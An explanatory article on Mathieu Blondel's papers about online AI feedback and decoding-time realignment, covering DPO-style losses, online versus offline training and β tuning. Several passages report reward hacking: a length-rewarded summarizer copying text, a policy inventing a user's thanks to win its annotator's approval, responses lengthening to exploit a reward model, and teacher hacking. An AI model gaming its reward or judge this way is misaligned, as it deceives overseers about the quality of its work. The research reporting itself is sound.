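# Mathieu Blondel's work on online AI feedback and decoding-time realignment of language models

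## Blondel's career and the training objective behind his alignment papers

Mathieu Blondel is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind in Paris. He works mainly on optimization and on loss functions, the formulas that measure how wrong a model's output is and guide its training. In February 2024 he and his colleagues released two papers on aligning language models, which means training them to respond in the way people want. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described online AI feedback (OAIF), in which a second language model judges a model's answers while that model is being trained. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) described DeRa, a way to make a trained model's alignment stronger or weaker without retraining it. Both papers are based on a trade-off between scoring well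 with a judge and staying close to the original model.

According to his website, Blondel received his PhD from Kobe University in 2013, spent the next six years at the research laboratories of the telecommunications company NTT in Kyoto, and joined Google in Paris in 2019. An older Google Research staff page, *Mathieu Blondel*, lists him in the Brain team, which Google later merged into Google DeepMind.

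Programmers are most likely to know Blondel's work through scikit-learn, a free Python library of standard machine learning methods. He co-wrote the 2011 paper on it with fifteen others. Much of his later research concerns operations that block gradient-based training. Neural networks learn by following derivatives, but an operation such as ranking a list has no useful derivative, so Blondel and his co-authors build smooth replacements. In 2017, he and Marco Cuturi introduced soft-DTW, a smooth version of dynamic time warping, which compares two time series by stretching them until they line up. He has also worked on implicit differentiation, a way to get the derivative of an optimization problem's solution without differentiating through every step of the solver. In 2020 he and his colleagues used it to tune the regularization strength of a statistical model, which was usually done by trying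 one value after another. DeRa addresses much the same problem in language models. He and Vincent Roulet also wrote a book-length draft on differentiable methods, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024).

Blondel's publication list also includes two reports on Google's models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Both have very long author lists, so his inclusion is weak evidence of what he worked on. The Gemma report lists him as a contributor, not a core contributor.

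### His part in the two papers

According to the OAIF paper's contribution statement, Shangmin Guo, then an intern from the University of Edinburgh, proposed the idea and wrote the first code. Biao Zhang ran the main experiments, and Blondel and Johan Ferret supervised the work and helped write the paper. Blondel is the last of the twelve authors and one of three corresponding authors. He is also the last author on DeRa, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher, and shares correspondence with the first author, Tianlin Liu of the University of Basel. Guo and Liu worked on both papers. ICML, one of the field's main conferences, accepted DeRa as a spotlight paper in 2024. Blondel lists no conference or journal for OAIF.

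Blondel does not seem to have said anything in public about AI risk or what he thinks alignment is for. His Bluesky posts between November 2024 and August 2025 are about papers and conferences, with the occasional joke. The closest he comes to commenting is a February 2025 repost of a co-author's announcement of their paper on "teacher hacking", where a model that learns by imitating another comes to exploit its teacher's imperfections.

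Both papers end with an impact statement, a short passage on social consequences. Guo and colleagues write that their method "paves the way for more scalable alignment with reduced human efforts" and that, because it relies on AI feedback, people should consider it within the larger context of responsible and safe AI. Liu and colleagues present DeRa as part of the effort to promote friendly, safe and harmless responses, and as a way to reduce the number of training runs. Neither statement discusses in detail any specific way the method could do harm.

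### From preferences to a reward

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over responses. It generates a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The notation π(y|x) denotes the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on good responses written by experts. This second stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Expert answers are expensive, and asking someone which of two answers is better costs much less. So in the next stage, the SFT model produces two responses to each prompt and a labeler picks the better one. Each choice yields a preference pair, consisting of a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

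A reward model turns these choices into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the standard recipe, which borrows an old statistical model of comparisons named after Bradley and Terry. It assumes that each response has a score r(x, y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%. To fit the reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the pairs, which makes the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would not change it, a property that DPO relies on.

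### The objective, and what β does

Now the model has to learn to earn a high reward. The model in training goes by the name of policy (π), and the model it started from, usually the SFT model, is the reference model (π_ref). The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero when the two models agree. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a log ratio of one nat means that a response is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Methods that optimize this objective by reinforcement learning are called RLHF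 when the preferences come from humans and RLAIF when they come from an AI.

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the problem would have an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π_β, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that they add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. This policy is best because, for a fixed prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π is π_β.

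Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because there are too many possible responses. Gemma 4, for instance, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵⁴ responses of just ten tokens. Developers therefore approximate the optimum by training a neural network, commonly with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

The formula still shows exactly what β does. Suppose that the reference model gives just two responses, each half the time, and that their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 10 the optimal policy gives the better one 52.5% of the time, so training has barely changed anything. With β = 1 it is 73%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.995%. (A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever β is. The objective only reweights what the model could already produce.)

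A β that is too high thus wastes the training, but one that is too low does more damage because the reward only approximates what people want. The reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy drifts further from them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score while its responses get worse. Liu and colleagues built a small example in which they rewarded a summarizer only for producing summaries within a certain range of lengths. Such a model can earn the full reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right point, and the quality of the summaries did fall as the length reward rose.

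Earlier experiments had found the same pattern with learned rewards. As Liu and colleagues recount, Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that letting the policy move further from the reference model raised rewards but made the text less natural. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries from models at different distances, and the ratings rose and then fell as the distance grew. A good β lies somewhere in between, but theory does not give its value. Researchers usually find it by training several models with different β and comparing them, and DeRa is meant to avoid this repeated training.

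### How DPO removes the reward model

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is cumbersome. It involves training several models, and the policy has to keep generating responses throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by running the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The intractable Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) appears in both and cancels. What remains is the margin

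m = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

or how much more log-probability the preferred response has gained, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. The difference in reward is βm. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

L_DPO = −log σ(βm).

This is a function of the policy alone, and developers can minimize it with ordinary gradient descent on a file of preference pairs.

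Suppose β = 0.1, and the preferred response has gained 3 nats over the reference model (making it about 20 times as probable) while the rejected one has lost 2. The margin m is then 5, so βm is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each pair's gradient weight is proportional to σ(−βm), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 here, so the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

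DPO solves the RLHF problem exactly only if the assumptions behind it hold. RLHF assumes that single scores can stand in for pairwise preferences and that a reward model will generalize to responses unlike those it was trained on. DPO drops the second assumption but keeps the first, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues questioned in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also attributes a practical concern to this group, that without a separate reward model DPO loses a source of regularization and the policy may put all its probability on one answer. This is plausible because the loss, −log σ(βm), keeps falling however large the margin m gets.

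Their alternative, identity policy optimization (IPO), sets a target for the margin and penalizes the squared distance from it. SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted to human preferences, stops pushing once the margin is large enough. All three losses are functions of the same m, in the form that Guo and colleagues use, and they treat the pair from the example quite differently:

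| Method | Loss | Loss at β = 0.1, m = 5 | Margin at which the loss reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | 0.47 | none |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2β))² | 0 | 5 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | 0.5 | 10 |

β values are therefore not comparable across methods. Guo and colleagues settled on 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC. With these values, the IPO loss was lowest at a margin of 0.5 nats, while the SLiC loss kept falling until the margin reached 500 nats.

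A good margin also does not guarantee that the policy favors the better response, because m measures change from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favor the worse response if the reference model preferred that response by more than the target margin.

### Online and on-policy

These losses don't depend on where the pairs come from, and Guo and colleagues define two distinctions to describe the options. Feedback is offline if someone collected the responses and judgments before training and the dataset then stays fixed. It is online if a judge, whether a person, a reward model or a language model, compares responses that the current policy has just generated. A training step is on-policy if the current policy generated the responses, and off-policy if another model or an earlier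 version of the policy did.

In practice, online feedback and on-policy training mostly go together. Offline training is off-policy even when the reference model wrote every response in the dataset, because the policy differs from the reference model after the first update. But online feedback can also lead to off-policy updates. If a judge compares two fresh responses during training, and the developers save that pair and train on it again a thousand steps later, the second update is off-policy because an older version of the policy wrote both responses. Guo and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a run mixes fresh pairs with old ones, and note that people seldom did this in early 2024.

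The reinforcement learning step of RLHF is online and on-policy, because the reward model scores responses the policy has just generated. But the reward model was usually trained on a fixed set of pairs, so as the policy changes, it has to score responses that are less and less like its training data. DPO, as most people used it, was both offline and off-policy. OAIF keeps the DPO loss and changes only where the preference pairs come from.

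## Online AI feedback, and whether feedback during training beats a fixed dataset

OAIF needs a set of prompts, an SFT model to start from, and a second language model to act as annotator. As Guo and colleagues describe it, each training step works like this:

1. Pick a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask the annotator which response is better.
3. Take one gradient step on the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss for that pair.

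The next step starts from the updated policy, so the pairs change as the policy does.

OAIF gives the annotator a prompt that describes a good response, followed by two responses numbered 1 and 2, and has it answer with the number of the better one. OAIF then uses the probabilities that the annotator assigns to "1" and "2". Language models tend to favor a response because of its position, so OAIF repeats the comparison with the order swapped and averages the results. Suppose the annotator gives a summary a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 44% when it comes second. The average is 57%, so the summary wins, although it would have lost if OAIF had used only the second order.

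### Why no gradient passes through the samples

The policy's parameters affect the loss in two ways. They set the probabilities inside the loss, and they also determine which responses the policy samples. The full gradient of the average loss ℓ therefore has two terms:

∇E[ℓ] = E[∇ℓ(x, y_w, y_l)] + E[ℓ · ∇ log(π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x))].

OAIF drops the term on the right. A stop-gradient makes the software treat the sampled responses and the annotator's choice as constants, as if they had come from a file. Reinforcement learning has to estimate a similar term from random samples, and it usually trains an extra model to reduce the noise. Dropping the term also removes an incentive for the policy to lower its average loss just by sampling pairs that it already orders correctly. However, it means that OAIF does not exactly minimize the average loss on its own samples.

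Two similar methods came out shortly before OAIF. Iterative DPO, by Xu and colleagues, uses a reward model to label the policy's new responses, so its judge falls out of date, as in RLHF. In self-rewarding language models, by Yuan and colleagues, the policy judges its own responses, so the judge can never be larger than the policy. OAIF's annotator can be any model and needs no preference dataset of its own, though it may still judge some kinds of response less well than others.

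### The 2024 experiments

Guo and colleagues used models from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family, with the extra-small PaLM 2-XS as the policy and the large PaLM 2-L as the annotator. They tested three tasks: TL;DR, which asks for summaries of online posts, and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness conversations. The offline models trained on the human preferences that come with these datasets. Three human raters scored the responses on a scale of 1 to 5.

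| Task | Loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR | IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR | SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

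In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, human raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with ties in 26%. Offline DPO overfitted. Its win rate against the SFT model, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. The human raters compared the best version of each model, so this drop doesn't explain their preferences.

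Length might explain some of online DPO's wins, since it wrote longer responses and both people and language models tend to prefer those. To check, the researchers sorted the TL;DR responses into six groups by length and compared human scores within each group. Online DPO still scored higher. They report this check only for TL;DR.

Guo and colleagues also tried to control response length on Helpfulness by changing only the annotator's prompt, asking it to favor "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short" responses. The average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, respectively. With RLHF, this would have required collecting new labels and training a new reward model. But quality fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the shortest setting lost almost all of the benefit of training. They suggest that the same method would work for values such as impartiality,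 but they did not test this.

A policy can exploit a prompted annotator too. In early runs, the policy began adding an invented user message that thanked the assistant, presumably because PaLM 2-L rated such responses higher. The researchers fixed this by prompting the annotator to count such responses as unhelpful.

### How much of the gain came from a strong annotator

None of this shows that being online is what helped. The offline models learned from human judgments of other models' responses, while the online models learned from PaLM 2-L's judgments of their own. Two things changed at once, and PaLM 2-L may simply have been a better teacher. Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with smaller annotators, and these are its win rates on TL;DR, judged by Gemini Pro:

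| Annotator | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

When the annotator was the same size as the policy, online training lost to training on the fixed human dataset in nearly two-thirds of comparisons. Human raters saw less of a difference, scoring the two models 3.41 and 3.46, but still found no advantage for online training. The choice of judge also mattered when both models were trained online. Online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the judge won less than 30% of comparisons with online DPO that used PaLM 2-L directly.

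The best evidence on the other side is a Helpfulness run that trained a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, on feedback from the weaker PaLM 2-XS. The policy beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% when PaLM 2-L was the annotator. A weak model can plausibly help a stronger one because choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that a more capable model does not always give much better feedback. But Guo and colleagues do not specify the size of the offline DPO model in this comparison. If it was PaLM 2-XS, as in their other experiments, the larger policy would account for some of the wins.

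In the same month, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raised a broader doubt about AI feedback in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models at the time were trained first on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage helped, sometimes raising win rates by more than ten points, but models fine-tuned only on answers written by GPT-4 did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers for fine-tuning and supplied the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing.

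These experiments used fixed pairs, so they don't test online feedback. They do suggest a baseline that the OAIF paper lacks, PaLM 2-XS fine-tuned on answers written by the annotator, PaLM 2-L. Without it, readers can't tell how much of OAIF's gain a developer could have got from that fine-tuning alone.

### Tests with the same labels on both sides

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in judges. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgment, both to relabel four public datasets and to evaluate the results. The offline policies trained directly on its labels. The online policies trained on feedback from a smaller preference model, which had itself been trained on those same labels, so they had no better information than the offline policies.

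Online policies still generally did better than offline ones at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, which should have favored offline training. This is much stronger evidence than the OAIF paper offers, although the policies were small T5 models (mostly 770 million parameters) and the comparison did not account for compute.

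They then saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order was little better than using the ordinary offline dataset on most tasks, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. The benefit therefore came mostly from each pair arriving while the policy was still likely to write such responses. Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy barely improved on the SFT model, even though those responses were of higher quality.

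The offline policies were better at telling good responses from bad, but the online policies wrote better responses. The offline policies ordered 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, against less than 50% for the online policies. Offline training had made both responses in a pair less likely, and the rejected one even less likely than the preferred one. This reduces the training loss, but the probability taken from both responses has to go to others that nobody has judged.

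### Two explanations for the gap

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes where that probability can go. Suppose that the reference model gives only responses A and B, half the time each, and people prefer A. A policy that gives A 73% of the time and B 27% has a DPO margin of about 1. A policy that gives A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7%, and some unseen response C the other 90% has the same margin, and therefore the same DPO loss. A KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples would rule out the second policy.

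They turn this into a theorem about coverage, the largest ratio C of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. If the learned reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most order C√ε, where C has to bound the ratio for every possible policy. Online RLHF has a guarantee of the same form, but its C only has to hold for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, where R is the largest reward the reward model can give. Language models give every response some probability, so C is finite, but over all policies it can be extremely large.

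Based on this argument, Song and colleagues propose a fix called HyPO, which runs DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples that need no labels. On TL;DR, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. So some of the benefit of online training doesn't require online feedback. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO.

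Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that coverage is the whole explanation, partly because explicit KL penalties do not close the gap. They find the gap puzzling because a reward model trained on a preference dataset contains no information that the dataset lacks, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

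In practice they don't. Swamy and colleagues trained a reward model on the same summary preferences as their DPO policy, sampled 25 responses per prompt, and ran DPO again on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With the same loss and settings, this beat offline DPO. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts added almost nothing, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make optimization easier.

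Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, a network can learn to judge accurately from limited data, and online training then only has to search for policies that score well. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size. They describe this explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which seems fair. In OAIF, however, the annotator did not learn from the preference dataset, so it brings in outside knowledge. OAIF could beat training on a fixed dataset for that reason, even if the gap that Swamy and colleagues study did not exist.

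### How fresh the responses need to be

Fully online training is slow because it has to pause before every update while the policy generates new responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this delay developers can avoid. In their semi-online method, a copy of the policy generates the responses, and the researchers update the copy only every s steps. Between updates, many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues. Setting s to 1 gives online training, and never updating the copy gives offline training.

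This is the cleanest test of the question, because every run starts from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all runs on a given task use the same judge. The judge was a reward model for general instructions and a program that checks the answer for mathematics. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, was included for comparison. AlpacaEval, in the table below, measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's responses to a fixed competitor's, corrected for length.

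| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| Online GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

Updating the copy every ten steps (s = 10) gave nearly the full benefit, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly stale pairs do no harm. In mathematics, even s = 100 worked, reaching 58.9% accuracy, but on general instructions it was unstable. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4o as judge, s = 10 scored 43.0 and online DPO scored 50.4.

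Online training had its own problems. On general instructions, responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer ones, so the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep. In mathematics, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied.

### The case for fixed data

A fixed dataset is much cheaper than online feedback. Guo and colleagues estimate that visibly changing a model's behavior with online feedback takes about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes about 512,000 calls to the annotator. One person could not give enough live feedback to personalize a model this way.

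Training on a fixed dataset can also produce much of the improvement. In the mathematics experiment above, offline DPO gained 6.3 points, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. It did worse on general instructions, but there the researchers used only 1,000 prompts and went through them all every 32 steps, so a larger fixed dataset might have narrowed the gap. The responses don't always have to come from the model being trained, either. When Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preferences over Llama 7B's responses, its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 71.1% when they used preferences over its own responses.

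The source of the fixed pairs also matters. Tang and colleagues got better offline results when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Swamy and colleagues found that when all the pairs came from the SFT model and GPT-4o labeled them, a round of online DPO from that SFT model only matched offline DPO. On Tang and colleagues' dataset from the Chatbot Arena website, fine-tuning on the preferred responses worked about as well offline as online, or slightly better.

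Blondel also compared fixed and fresh data in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a small student model can get closer to its larger teacher while getting further from the truth. Normally nobody can measure the truth, so the team used a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, to define it. Both teacher and student first learned from a limited set of the oracle's responses, and then the student learned from the teacher alone.

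Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's responses. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, even on new prompts, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Generating new responses during training prevented this, whether they came from the teacher or the student. The responses therefore didn't have to be on-policy, and the researchers conclude that diversity was the main factor. A larger fixed dataset or more varied prompts also helped.

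This differs from Tang and colleagues' result, in which a varied dataset in the wrong order was not enough. This may be because timing matters more when each example contains little information. A preference pair only records which of two responses is better, while the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Online DPO in 2026

Developers use online DPO in current models. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of open models from the French company Mistral, describes it as the last stage of training, after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation and instruction-following. For the reasoning models, the developers remove the thinking before a reward model scores the answer. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles both images and text, also describes an online DPO stage, in which the reward model's confidence sets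 the strength of each preference, so a 55% judgment has less effect than a near-certain one. This stage reduced the share of responses that never end to 3.8%.

Both reports used fresh samples, as Guo and colleagues did, but judged them with a reward model, which OAIF was meant to replace. Some researchers still use the original version. *What Is Missing* (2026), which proposes a new way to rate responses, cites Guo and colleagues and uses online DPO because it needs neither a reward model nor a ready-made dataset. Training software also supports the method. Lanchantin and colleagues ran their online and semi-online experiments in fairseq2, an open library from Meta.

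## Decoding-time realignment: changing the strength of alignment without retraining

Whether feedback is online or offline, developers have to find a good β, and each value they try takes another training run. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that repeating the reinforcement learning used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes at least 70,000 hours on an A100 GPU, even for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Few developers could afford to do that several times to tune β.

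DeRa needs only one aligned model and the reference model it started from. It combines their predictions while generating text, and a setting called λ makes the combination approximate a model trained with a different β.

### Deriving the mixture

Changing the strength from β to β/λ changes the factor by which the optimal policy reweights each response from exp(r/β) to exp(λr/β), which is the old factor raised to the power λ:

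π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [exp(r(x, y)/β)]^λ.

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side becomes a probability after dividing by its sum over all responses. The formula still contains the reward, but the rearrangement that DPO uses gives

exp(r(x, y)/β) = Z(x) · π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Substituting this into the first formula produces a factor Z(x)^λ, which cancels because it depends only on the prompt. The result is

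π_{β/λ}(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · [π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^λ / (sum of the same expression over all responses).

One aligned model and its reference model therefore determine the optimal policy at every other alignment strength. The numerator equals π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ, so Liu and colleagues call the result a geometric mixture.

The sum over all responses is still impossible to compute. DeRa therefore applies the formula to one token at a time, so that the sum only covers the vocabulary. Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, so multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding multiples of logits:

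next-token probabilities = softmax[λ · h_aligned + (1 − λ) · h_ref].

At each step, both models compute logits from the prompt and the response so far, and DeRa mixes these logits, samples a token and adds it to the response. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, as if β were infinite, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. Values between 0 and 1 approximate training with a larger β. Values above 1 approximate training with a smaller β, because they give the reference logits a negative weight and so move the mixture past the aligned model in the direction that training moved it.

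Suppose there are two possible tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the aligned model gives them 0.5 each. Alignment has cut the odds of the first token from 4:1 to 1:1, a factor of 4. With λ = 0.5, DeRa divides the odds by √4 = 2, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. With λ = 2, it divides the odds by 4² = 16, which gives 0.2 and 0.8.

### Why the per-token version is only approximate

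For a single token, DeRa computes the mixture exactly. For longer responses it usually does not, as this example with three possible two-token responses shows:

| Response | Reference | Aligned | Exact mixture, λ = 2 | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 50% | 50% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| BD | 25% | 40% | 54.2% | 47.1% |
| BE | 25% | 10% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

Both models start with A half the time, so mixing their first-token logits leaves A at 50% for any λ. Alignment made BD 1.6 times as probable and BE 0.4 times as probable. At λ = 2 these factors are squared to 2.56 and 0.16, which average 1.36, so the exact mixture gives responses starting with B 36% more weight than the one starting with A. DeRa does not include this increase when choosing the first token because it mixes only the next-token logits.

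The error is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and small in between. At λ = 0.5, the exact mixture starts with A 51.3% of the time. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning by mixing existing models, uses the same token-by-token shortcut and also treats it as an approximation.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a sampler that gets closer to the exact mixture by keeping many partial responses at once and repeatedly shifting effort from the less promising ones to the more promising ones. Its estimates converge on the right answer as the number of partial responses grows, but each extra one adds computation.

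A second gap would remain even if DeRa computed the mixture perfectly, because the identity holds for theoretical optima, while real training stops early and the network can't represent every distribution. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that any trained model is still exactly optimal for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref). The mixture therefore strengthens or weakens whatever the model learned, including its mistakes. A model retrained with a different β might learn something else.

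### Tests against retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested DeRa by training a model at β = 0.1, using DeRa to imitate other strengths, and comparing the results with new models trained at those strengths.

The simplest test used the summarizer that they rewarded only for length. The summarizer was T5-small, a Google model from 2019, and the target length was 40 to 50 tokens. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards across the values of λ, and their summaries had similar length distributions.

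In a more realistic test on TL;DR, the researchers used reinforcement learning against a reward model to train T5-Large, a larger model, with β = 0.1. They then tried λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to β from 0.2 down to 0.01, and used PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. Values of λ above 1 improved the win rate, which suggested that β = 0.1 had been too large, and retraining confirmed this. When the researchers aligned the model with DPO instead, the best λ was below 1, so the same β had been too small.

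They also measured pairwise accuracy, the share of human-labeled pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token. DeRa's accuracy was close to that of the retrained models at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. DeRa can thus find a good range of β even where its probabilities differ from those of a retrained model.

A small study of hallucination used PaLM 2 and 60 training examples. The task was to turn a list of arguments for and against a policy into prose without adding anything. In an example about student debt, the output at λ = 0.011 included an invented point about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 it contained only the listed arguments, and at λ = 5 it repeated them word for word, with stray characters inserted. Liu and colleagues present this as a qualitative example, and the study is too small to support more than that.

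### Zephyr-7b and the lost mathematics

The most useful result came from Zephyr-7b, an open chat model based on Mistral 7B. Its developers had aligned it with DPO at β = 0.1, which made it better at conversation but cut its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 36.47 to 12.74.

Liu and colleagues ran DeRa at eleven values of λ from 0 to 2 and scored the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in conversations from 1 to 10. The score had roughly reached its maximum by λ = 1, so stronger alignment offered little gain, but it was already close to that maximum at λ = 0.5. They guessed that a model trained at this lower strength, β = 0.2, would keep more of the SFT model's mathematical ability, and they trained one to test this.

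| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 36.47 | 43.58 | – | 59.78 |
| Original Zephyr, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 7.37 | 59.23 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 7.23 | 61.55 |

The retrained model recovered nearly three-quarters of the loss on GSM8K but scored 0.14 lower on MT-Bench. It also scored somewhat lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The improvement on GSM8K accounts for all of the rise in the average, which covers GSM8K, TruthfulQA and four other benchmarks.

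Liu and colleagues recommend using DeRa this way, to find a promising strength with little compute before retraining only at that strength. However, the DeRa sweep measured conversational performance, while the GSM8K scores come from the retrained model. The results therefore show that the sweep helped identify a better β, but not that a DeRa mixture itself would have preserved mathematical performance.

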